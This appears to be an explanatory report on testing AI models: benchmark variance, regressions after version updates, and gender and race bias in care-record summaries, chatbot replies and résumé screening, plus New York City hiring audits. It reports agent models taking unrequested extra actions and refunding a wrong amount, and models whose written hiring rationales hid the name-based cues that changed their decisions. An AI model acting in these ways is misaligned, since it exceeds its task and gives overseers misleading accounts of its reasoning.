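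A benchmark's total score can also shift from run to run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one set-up on the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the LLM judge, which wrote new marking criteria each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

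Repeated runs are mainly useful for finding out which items changed, and do much less to make the average more precise. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 coding problems to 16 models and estimated that even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score by at most 23%. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of problems, and only adding more problems can reduce it.

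Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer, or the distance between the two versions' predictions, could show in advance which items an update will break. They found that no signal was best on every kind of task. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while other signals helped more often on code and harder mathematics. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial services don't provide, so a customer has little choice but to rerun the items to find out which ones got worse.

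OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before switching, but few software projects seem to do so. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied 5,139 code changes in which open-source projects replaced OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models that were due to retire or already retired. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though some developers may have tested without saying so. For models that have been shut down, Kim estimates that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, when developers could no longer run the old model for comparison.

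### Other vendors and office workflows

The pattern also appears outside OpenAI. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used successive versions of four model families to rate how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the ratings with human ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7% of the ratings went from right to wrong. Each version rated each item only once in this comparison, so some of the 5.7% will be noise. Larger changes in agreement depended on the prompt. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement on one test set fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. An organisation that uses an LLM judge to check its outputs would also need to recheck the judge after every update.

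Toloka tested OpenAI's models on tasks closer to office work. It has a commercial interest in the result because it sells training data and evaluations, and markets small models tuned to a customer's tasks as a cheaper replacement for the large vendors' services. In July 2026, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 on 711 simulated workflows in areas such as airlines, logistics and bank human resources. The model had to read records and policies, then leave a database in exactly the right state. Each workflow ran five times.

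On the workflows, Sol scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.5 at medium effort and 4.0 points below at a higher setting, even though it led on seven of eight public agent tests. GPT-5.5 had scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.4 on the same workflows. Xu and Wu also found that scores rose and then fell on IFBench and mathematics, but kept rising on SuperGPQA.

Toloka also counted workflows that flipped, meaning that one version succeeded in at least four of five runs and the other in at most one. Across four comparisons, two with Sol and two with the related model Terra, it found 123 flips for the worse and 30 for the better. Five runs are too few to confirm most individual flips, but chance alone would produce about as many in each direction.

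These losses were more serious than a stray greeting. In about 40 of the 123 cases, the model took an extra action, such as opening a duplicate ticket, and in about 30 it wrote a wrong value. One model correctly calculated that a traveller was owed $662, then refunded $697. Claude Sonnet, also an AI model, sorted the cases, and two passes over the same cases gave the same detailed label 77% of the time.

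Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and it acknowledges that an unseen change in OpenAI's service between those dates could explain part of the gap. Xu and Wu collected all their answers within about two weeks, so such a change is less likely to explain their results. They also released every answer. Toloka published its run-by-run results and scripts but not the workflows, so outsiders can recompute the averages but cannot check whether the tasks were fair.

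## London care records: summaries that changed with the person's gender

The comparisons so far measured how well models did a job, but not whether the results depended on whom the job was about. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this on social workers' notes about older people. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), took real care records from a London local authority and had each model summarise each record twice, with only the person's gender changed. Google's Gemma wrote differently about men and women. Llama 3, a Meta model of similar size released in the same year, showed no significant difference on any measure.

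Councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who has never met someone may form a first impression from a summary. If a model leaves out a woman's chest infection but would have mentioned a man's, she may seem to need less help than a man with the same infection.

### 617 records in two versions

The data covered 3,046 older adults from 2010 to 2020. Rickman used the "pen portraits" in which social workers describe a person's needs at the time of an assessment. He kept the 2,030 portraits of at least 200 words, then removed duplicates and portraits that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's gender were changed. He also removed portraits of more than 500 words because his computer ran out of memory on them.

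Llama 3 first copied each portrait, correcting only spelling, punctuation and typing errors, so that both versions would contain the same corrections. It then rewrote the clean copy for the other gender. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with reduced mobility. A program compared the versions sentence by sentence, and Rickman dropped any pair whose sentence or word counts differed, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age of the people described was 82.5.

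Four models summarised both versions of every record. Gemma and Llama 3 are from 2024, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART are from 2019 and were included for comparison. Each model summarised each version six times, five times with a length limit of between 50 and 300 tokens and once with no limit.

617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

That makes 14,808 pairs, or 3,702 for each model. LSE's press statement, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

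Rickman's standard was counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to treat a person as it would if only their gender were different:

P(output | this record, woman) = P(output | this record, man), for every possible output

The formula uses probabilities because a language model rarely writes the same summary twice, even when the record is unchanged. A difference within one pair of summaries therefore proves little, but one that recurs over thousands of pairs is much harder to put down to chance.

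### Sentiment, themes and single words

Rickman first measured sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds, with two existing programs. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative. Regard, which was built to detect demographic bias, gives a score from 0 to 1.

Before using them, he checked that they gave the male and female versions of the original portraits the same scores. A third program, based on the DistilBERT model, failed this check. The appendices to Rickman's working paper of the same title (March 2025) show that it scored the male versions about 0.007 lower, although the texts were otherwise identical. That is as large as the gap Regard later measured in Gemma's summaries, so a biased measure alone could have produced a finding of this size.

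To compare the summaries, Rickman fitted a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model suited to repeated measurements of the same records. In simplified form:

sentiment = baseline + model + gender + (model × gender) + length limit + record + chance

The record term accounts for some people being more ill than others. The "model × gender" term allows the gender gap to differ between models. With SiEBERT, for example, the score for men was 0.0094 lower than for women in summaries by BART, the baseline model, and Gemma's gap was 0.033 larger. Gemma's full gap was therefore about 0.042, or roughly four percentage points fewer positive sentences about men.

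The second measure counted words on four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language (words such as "rude" or "excessive"). Rickman used Llama 3 and Gemma to find suitable terms in the original portraits, then trimmed the lists by hand. Both versions of a portrait used these terms equally often, so any difference in the totals came from the summaries. A chi-squared test then checked whether each total was split more unevenly between the two versions than chance would explain.

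The third measure looked at every word separately, using a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts:

log(expected count) = baseline + β × male + length limit + record

Here "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, so a word appears e^β times as often in summaries about men. For "unable" in Gemma's summaries, β was 0.30, so the word appeared about 1.35 times as often for men, which matches the raw counts of 373 for men and 276 for women. Rickman counted a word as different only if the difference was significant in both this regression and a separate test of the word's totals. He adjusted the second test for the thousands of words he had checked.

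| Men compared with women | Gemma | Llama 3 | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SiEBERT) | −0.042 | +0.006 | −0.009 | +0.010 |
| Sentiment (Regard) | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.004 | +0.005 |
| Physical health terms | +4.7% | −0.6% | 0.0% | +1.3% |
| Mental health terms | +8.1% | −0.6% | +6.0% | −3.3% |
| Physical appearance terms | +9.9% | −0.5% | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Subjective terms | 0.0% | −1.3% | +5.7% | +3.8% |
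| Single words that differed | 34 | 0 | 21 | 2 |

Gemma's differences in sentiment and in the first three themes were significant, as was BART's in subjective terms. None of Llama 3's were.

Gemma's summaries about women had a more positive tone, but this didn't benefit the women, because a summary sounds more cheerful when it leaves out an illness. Sentiment is also a crude measure here. The scores from SiEBERT and Regard had a correlation of only 0.09, and the two programs gave opposite results on whether longer summaries were more positive or more negative. At most, the sentiment result shows that Gemma's summaries differed in some way, and seeing how they differed requires the word counts.

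The average differences were small. Gemma used 15,065 physical health terms for men and 14,391 for women, or about one extra term for men in every five or six summaries. The chi-squared test also treats each word as independent, but words about an illness tend to cluster, so the test probably makes the theme results look more certain than they are.

The sentiment result held up better under checks that allowed for such clustering. Rickman drew 1,000 new samples of the records at random, with repeats, and refitted the regression to each. Gemma's gender gap was significant in all 1,000 samples when measured with SiEBERT and in 962 with Regard. Llama 3's was significant in 40 and 32 respectively, slightly fewer than the 50 expected by chance at the usual cut-off of 0.05. Four other kinds of regression produced the same results for Gemma and Llama 3, while the results for BART and T5 were significant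 in some regressions and not in others.

### What Gemma left out about women

Gemma summarised the same care record for an 84-year-old living alone twice, once with the person as a man and once as a woman. In the first summary, Mr Smith has a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". In the second, Mrs Smith is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. Someone using these summaries to decide whom to visit first could easily choose Mr Smith.

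Other pairs show a similar loss of detail. In one, the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was underweight, while the woman had ongoing issues with inadequate food intake. Rickman chose these pairs as illustrations, so they are more striking than a typical pair.

The word counts show the same pattern. Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for a woman. It used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, often to introduce a remark about how well a woman was managing. But it also used "able" more often for men (848 times against 689), so part of the pattern seems to be that Gemma described men's abilities and limitations more directly.

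If a diagnosis appeared in only one of a pair of summaries, the model had either omitted it from one or invented it in the other. To find inventions, Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and checked whether each term he found was in the original record. Among almost 1.6 million combinations of summary and term, he found 18 inventions, 11 about women and 7 about men. The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from omission. The search covered only medical terms, so it could not find other fabrications, such as an invented income.

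The older models' summaries differed by gender in other ways. BART used "disable" 18 times for women and never for men, the reverse of Gemma's pattern with "disabled". It also added a sentence to one woman's summary, but not to the man's, saying that she kept making unwise decisions about her care. From the same record, T5 described a man as fine and a woman as dishevelled.

This was a clear reason for an organisation choosing between Gemma and Llama 3 to prefer Llama 3 for summarising care records. Bias tests on other material had mixed results. Rickman cites one comparison in which Llama 3 did better than Gemma on counterfactual fairness, and another study that found higher gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia.

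### How a swap test can mislead

Changing the gender in a record can make other details unusual. A history of mastectomy, for example, is unusual in a man, so a model that handles it differently may be reacting sensibly. Rickman removed portraits that mentioned sex-specific body parts or domestic violence. This made the comparison fairer, but it means the study did not test how the models handle such cases, where assumptions about gender may do the most harm.

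A swap can also be incomplete. If a record about Mr Smith still contains a stray "her", the model may treat the sentence as being about someone else. Rickman's comparison of word counts would show an added or missing detail, but it left out gendered words and very common ones, so it could miss a stray pronoun. Changing every pronoun would change too much, because care records also mention relatives and carers whose gender should stay the same. Spouses are especially difficult, because if Mrs Smith becomes Mr Smith and still has a husband, the record describes a same-sex couple, but if the husband becomes a wife, the test changes the gender of two people.

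A model that swaps the gender in a text can also change the text in other ways. Because more of the original portraits were about women, Llama 3 had rewritten 59% of the male versions but only 41% of the female ones, so any side effect of the rewriting would appear more often in the texts about men. This is unlikely to explain Gemma's results, since all four models received the same texts and the others did not show the same pattern. Llama 3 may have had an advantage from summarising texts in its own wording. Repeating the test with an unrelated model making the swaps would show whether it did.

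Many differences in wording have no effect on care. The largest difference in Gemma's summaries was the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma often began a woman's summary with a statement that the text described her needs, whereas it began a man's with the needs themselves. The extra words are harmless in themselves, but in a 50-token summary they leave less room for diagnoses. Rickman found no sign that the gender gap in sentiment depended on the length limit, which suggests that lack of room was not the main cause of the omissions.

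Judging whether "requires assistance" leads to less care than "unable" takes someone who knows how care decisions are made, and a statistical test cannot replace that knowledge. No care professionals rated the summaries in this study, and Rickman recommends adding expert review to the word counts. Experts could also catch serious differences that are too rare to be statistically significant. For example, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 for men. This could be chance, but a single unfounded remark of this kind in a woman's file could affect how a social worker treats her.

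### Which models councils used

According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities used language models to support social workers, but it was unclear which models, so Gemma may not have been among them. The headline of Murray's (2025) *Guardian* report stated that AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, which goes further than the study. Rickman generated all the summaries himself for research. No social worker used them, and the study did not measure whether anyone's care changed.

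Google said its teams would examine the findings. It also pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, although the third was already available, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. This is a fair objection to applying the results to newer versions, but it does not show that those versions are better.

Other organisations can repeat the test on newer models using the code Rickman (2024) released as *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc*. The real records must stay private, so the code comes with about 400 synthetic case notes written by language models. On these notes, too, Gemma mentioned physical and mental health significantly more often for men, and Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences.

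### Replaying ChatGPT messages under different names

OpenAI ran a much larger test of the same kind on its own products. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when it is given a different name for the user. Bias here could harm the user, whereas in the care records it could harm the person described. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

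Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent up to January 2024, after removing personal information. They sent each one to the model again under names people tend to associate with a particular gender or race. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. They tested six models and sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code.

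The researchers used GPT-4o as an LLM judge to compare pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. At first, they told it which group had received each answer, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they had switched the groups. They then hid the groups and asked it whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to whom.

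The researchers also had to separate the effect of a name from ordinary variation between answers. In one example, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that the model chooses each meaning half the time, whatever the name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. But in another 25% it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated a net rate:

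net rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

In this example the net rate is zero. If the model instead chose education for 60% of women and 40% of men, 36% of pairs would match the stereotype (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% would reverse it (0.4 × 0.4), giving a net rate of 20%.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. But the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2% when users asked it to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. An organisation that used GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly for open-ended writing would have learned little about its risk from the overall figure. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers, such as their accuracy or clarity.

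For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written. A swap test should therefore supply the personal attribute the same way the real system does.

To check the judge, the researchers asked human raters to assess some of the same pairs, using requests from public datasets. For gender, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average human ratings. The correlations were lower for race: 0.75 for comparisons of Asian-sounding with white-sounding names, 0.67 for Black-sounding names and 0.34 for Hispanic-sounding names. OpenAI's low reported rates of racial stereotypes are therefore less certain than those for gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a judge from another company, reached 0.85 for gender, so that result does not seem to depend on OpenAI having graded its own models. For Hispanic-sounding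 names, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69, much closer agreement with people than GPT-4o had.

The study covered only English, two genders and four racial groups. It changed only the name, so it could not detect whether a model gives people worse answers because of how they write. Because the requests are private, outsiders cannot repeat the study on them, but Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions needed to run the profile version of the test on other requests.

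### A swap test for hospital notes

A data team at NHS England, which runs England's health service, adapted Rickman's method for hospitals. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates fictional patients and their hospital notes, so that developers can test AI tools without using real patients' records. The first public set has 70 patients, each with 20 to 50 notes.

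The software includes a bias test in which a language model changes the patient's gender throughout the notes. LLM judges can then compare the discharge summaries that an AI tool writes from the original and changed notes. Poulett and colleagues provide this test but report no bias results. Anyone who runs it should first check whether the judges overreact to a stated gender, as OpenAI's did.

Synthetic notes can also have their own faults. GPT-4o, which wrote the notes, at first gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, until the team drew allergies at random according to how common they are in the population. Poulett and colleagues warn that such notes can reproduce the biases of the model that wrote them and tend to describe average cases. Rickman's synthetic care notes led to the same main findings as the real ones, which is encouraging, but a hospital's own files will include unusual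 patients whom synthetic notes leave out.

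## Résumé screening: bias scores that do not predict who is shortlisted

Rickman's swap test on care records compared what a model wrote about two versions of the same person. Résumé screening adds a cut-off, because the model scores or ranks the applicants and the employer interviews only those near the top. A published bias score usually summarises how a model scores everyone, so it can show little bias even when the shortlist favours some groups. It is also measured with someone else's prompts, and a model can treat groups differently once an employer adds its own details and instructions. A published score therefore cannot replace a test on the employer's own hiring task.

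### Equal averages, unequal shortlists

In an invented example, a model scores ten applicants out of 100 and the employer interviews the top three.

| | Scores | Average | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 85, 83, 81, 79, 77 | 81 | 0 of 5 |
| Men | 92, 91, 90, 89, 38 | 80 | 3 of 5 |

Women score one point higher on average, yet men get all three interviews. One man's very low score pulls down the men's average but does not affect the shortlist, because he was never near the top.

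Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, checked how often bias measures go wrong in this way. They tested ten open-weight language models on two tasks. For résumé screening, they took four real job listings and had GPT-3.5 write six résumés for each, some strong and some weak. They then added names that suggested one of eight groups: white, Black, Asian or Hispanic women and men. Every simulated pool had one candidate from each group, and the models ranked the candidates by how well they seemed to fit the job. In the other task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries.

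Cyberey and colleagues simulated many rounds of selection and measured the real gap between groups in two ways:

demographic parity gap = share of group A selected − share of group B selected

equal opportunity gap = the same difference, counting only qualified candidates

The equal opportunity gap is harder to use in real hiring, because someone has to decide who was qualified, and an employer's past decisions may be biased.

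They then checked whether common bias measures predicted these gaps. One was the difference between the groups' average scores. Two others compare the whole spread of scores: Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions overlap, and earth mover's distance measures how far the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The researchers proposed rank-biserial correlation as an alternative. It pairs every member of one group with every member of the other:

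rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which A ranks higher − share in which B ranks higher

In the invented example, men rank higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and women in 5, so the value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favour of men.

The table gives the correlation between each measure and the real gaps. A value of 1 would mean the measure predicted the gaps perfectly, and a value near 0 means it barely predicted them.

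| Bias measure | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all candidates | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average gap worked fairly well for essays but failed for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the distribution of scores explains the difference. The essay scores were roughly symmetrical, but most résumé scores were near the top, with a few extremely low ones, like the men's scores in the example.

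When the researchers ranked the ten models by the usual bias measures, models with larger selection gaps in résumé screening often ranked as fairer than models with smaller gaps. An employer that picked the model with the best bias score could have ended up with one of the largest selection gaps.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the study does not show how large the gaps are in current products. But the arithmetic behind the failure does not depend on a model's age. Rank-biserial correlation did well partly because, like a shortlist, it depends only on the order of the candidates, but it can still miss a problem at the top. If a model ranks four people in the order man, woman, woman, man, the man ranks higher in two of the four man-woman pairs and the woman in the other two, so the correlation is zero.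 Yet if the employer interviews only one person, it will be a man. The safest measure is the share of each group on the shortlist, at the cut-off the employer will use.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

Even a correct measure can mislead if the test prompt is too simple. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with two existing tests in which a short instruction not to discriminate had removed nearly all bias. Karvonen and Marks kept an instruction like this and added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some runs, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

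The résumés came from real people in information technology, and the researchers changed the names to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate. They gave each model one résumé at a time and asked it to decide whether to offer an interview. The main tests covered three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B).

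With the simple prompt, the open models interviewed Black and white candidates at rates within about two percentage points of each other. With Meta's company details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first made those gaps disappear, but the top-10% instruction brought them back. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet there.)

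Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were usually smaller.

Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, from a basic reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and averaged the results, but for one combination of model, context and instruction the gap reached 15 points. Because the main results all include one of these instructions, they cannot show whether the instructions pushed the models towards Black and female candidates. The researchers did test whether the models were responding to phrases about diversity in Meta's description. When they removed those phrases, the commercial models' gaps stayed about the same size.

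Reading the models' explanations would not have helped a manager find the bias, because the reasons given for each rejection were ordinary comments about the candidate. The researchers searched the explanations for references to race or gender, had GPT-4o review them as well, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

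Removing names from résumés may not prevent racial bias. In another experiment, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to suggest that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory to suggest that a candidate was white. The open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college also signals prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole gap, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

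That suppression was also their proposed remedy. They gave a model texts about people from two groups and averaged its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that tracks race or gender. For each new activation v, they moved the part that lies along u to a neutral midpoint, b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is how far the activation lies along the direction. After the change, every candidate has the same value along that direction. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Mistral Small to 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a commercial service cannot apply it.

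The test was still simpler than real hiring. The prompts typically had no detailed job description, and adding one might widen or narrow the gaps. All of these models now have successors. An employer should not assume that its own model favours the same groups, or that an anti-bias instruction that worked in a published test will work with its own prompt.

### Why other studies found different biases

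Other tests have found smaller gaps, or gaps in other directions. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found race and gender differences of only 1 to 2%. Cyberey and colleagues found that Gemma 7B disadvantaged white women and Hispanic men relative to white men when screening candidates for a financial analyst job.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, describes a broader test. Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. The chosen person benefited in half of them, such as promotions and mortgages, and lost out in the rest, such as layoffs and evictions. The two people had different documents, and each pair appeared twice with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped, so neither group had better documents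 overall.

In the favourable situations, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When Rozado removed the gender field but kept the names, the figure fell to 54.1%. In the unfavourable situations, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time, close to half. Ethnicity made very little difference. The models chose white candidates slightly less often in favourable situations, and that difference disappeared without the ethnicity field.

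Much of the disagreement probably comes from how models have to decide in each test. A model that judges one résumé at a time can give two good candidates an interview even if it slightly prefers one, but that preference can decide the outcome when it must choose between them. Rozado notes that in an earlier study, models favoured women when they compared two résumés but came closer to parity when they rated each résumé separately. An instruction to accept only the top 10% may have a similar effect by leaving more candidates close to the cutoff.

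When a model must choose between two candidates, the order in which they are listed can also affect its choice. The models Rozado tested chose the first person listed in 57.2% of the favourable decisions, a larger effect than gender had. An employer that compares candidates in pairs should run each pair in both orders. Otherwise, if the woman is always listed first, a preference for the first position will look like a preference for women.

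The findings on ethnicity are harder to reconcile. Karvonen and Marks found average gaps of up to 11 points between Black and white candidates, while Rozado found almost none. This may be because Rozado tested different models, with prompts that described many kinds of decision and included no real company's culture statement. Each choice was also between two different documents, whose contents may have outweighed the labels. This explanation is tentative because nobody has varied these features one at a time. The studies do agree that a gap measured on one task is a poor guide to the gap on another.

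### Names, dialects and other cues

Names are a convenient way to signal race or gender in a test, but they can also signal age or social class, so a model that reacts to a name may not be reacting to race or gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. The study used three models (GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B) and 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for health, salary or legal advice.

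The researchers signalled race by giving the model the user's first name, stating the user's race outright, or putting earlier chats by real people of that race before the question. For Black users, they also rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had" became "I done had". They designed the questions so that race and gender should not change the answer. For each question, they measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue, then checked whether different cues moved the same answers in the same direction.

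Three separate lists of names gave almost identical results, with correlations of about 0.99. Results for names and stated race were fairly similar, with a correlation of about 0.84. Results for earlier chats correlated at about 0.7 with those for other kinds of cue, and results for dialect at only about 0.49. The kind of cue mattered more than the group. The correlation between Black and white users was about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, compared with 0.66 for the same group with different kinds of cue.

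That last comparison overstates the problem somewhat. Adding any name to a prompt may change the answer, and this shared effect makes the results for Black and white names look alike. But direct comparisons of Black and white users were also inconsistent. Average outcomes were close to equal with names and earlier chats, but stated race and dialect often produced a gap. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

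The study did not cover hiring, but the criticism applies to any test that uses names alone. A tester can respond by choosing cues that appear in the employer's own files, such as names, colleges and memberships on a résumé, or writing style in a cover letter. Because the three name lists agreed so closely, a different kind of cue is more useful than a second list, which adds little. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, names and colleges gave results in the same direction, which makes their finding more convincing than if they had used names alone.

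If the cues give different results, the tester should report each one separately, because two real effects could cancel out in an average. It also helps to swap names within a group, for example one white woman's name for another. If that changes as many decisions as a swap between groups, the results show sensitivity to names in general but no clear sign of racial bias. In a dialect test, someone who knows the dialect must check that the meaning has stayed the same, as Tonneau and colleagues arranged for their prompts.

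Small tests can easily miss a gap. Suppose that changing the name changes the decision on 10% of résumés, with 7.5% going in favour of women and 2.5% in favour of men, for a net gap of 5 points. The standard error of the gap is:

√((0.075 + 0.025 − 0.05²) / number of résumés)

With 100 résumés, the standard error is about 3.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −1 to 11 points, which includes zero. With 400 résumés, the interval runs from about 2 to 8 points. The real prompt, company description and cut-off should stay fixed throughout, since changing any of them could change the result.

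### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a different kind of test for automated hiring and promotion tools. The city passed the law in 2021, and it has been in effect since July 2023, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

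The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to cases where an employer relies only on the tool's score, ranking or recommendation, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore does not cover an employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors. It may also not cover a model that only summarises résumés, although Gemma's care summaries show that summaries can differ by gender.

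The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process may disadvantage a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still meet the audit requirement.

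By this measure, Rozado's result would look worse than "slightly more often" suggests. Each pair had one woman and one man, so the men's impact ratio in the favourable situations was 43.6 / 56.4, or 0.77.

Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The combined ratios can reveal gaps that the ratio for sex alone hides. In the city's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 compared with Hispanic men, who tied for the highest-scoring group. Only 12 Asian women applied and three of them scored well, so one more high score would have raised their ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

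When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore have a biased shortlist and still get a perfect impact ratio of 1. In the earlier example, the four candidates were ranked in the order man, woman, woman, man. One man and one woman are above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, although a man gets the only interview.

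Unlike a swap test, an impact ratio compares the selection rates of real groups of applicants, who may differ in experience. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men but the tool marks them down, both groups can be selected at the same rate, giving a ratio of 1. A swap test would detect that bias, but it would miss a requirement that excludes many women whatever name is on the résumé, so an employer needs both.

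### How pooled data can hide one employer

The city's rule generally requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. Auditors can use test data, such as invented applicants, only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit.

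Pooling makes the sample larger and can hide a small employer's results. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 | 525 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

Employer B selects women half as often as men but can publish an audit with a ratio of 0.95. This could happen with the same software if the two employers set different cut-offs or hire for different jobs.

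In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 from 31 organisations. They found that readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Several companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted results that seemed to come from the same analysis.

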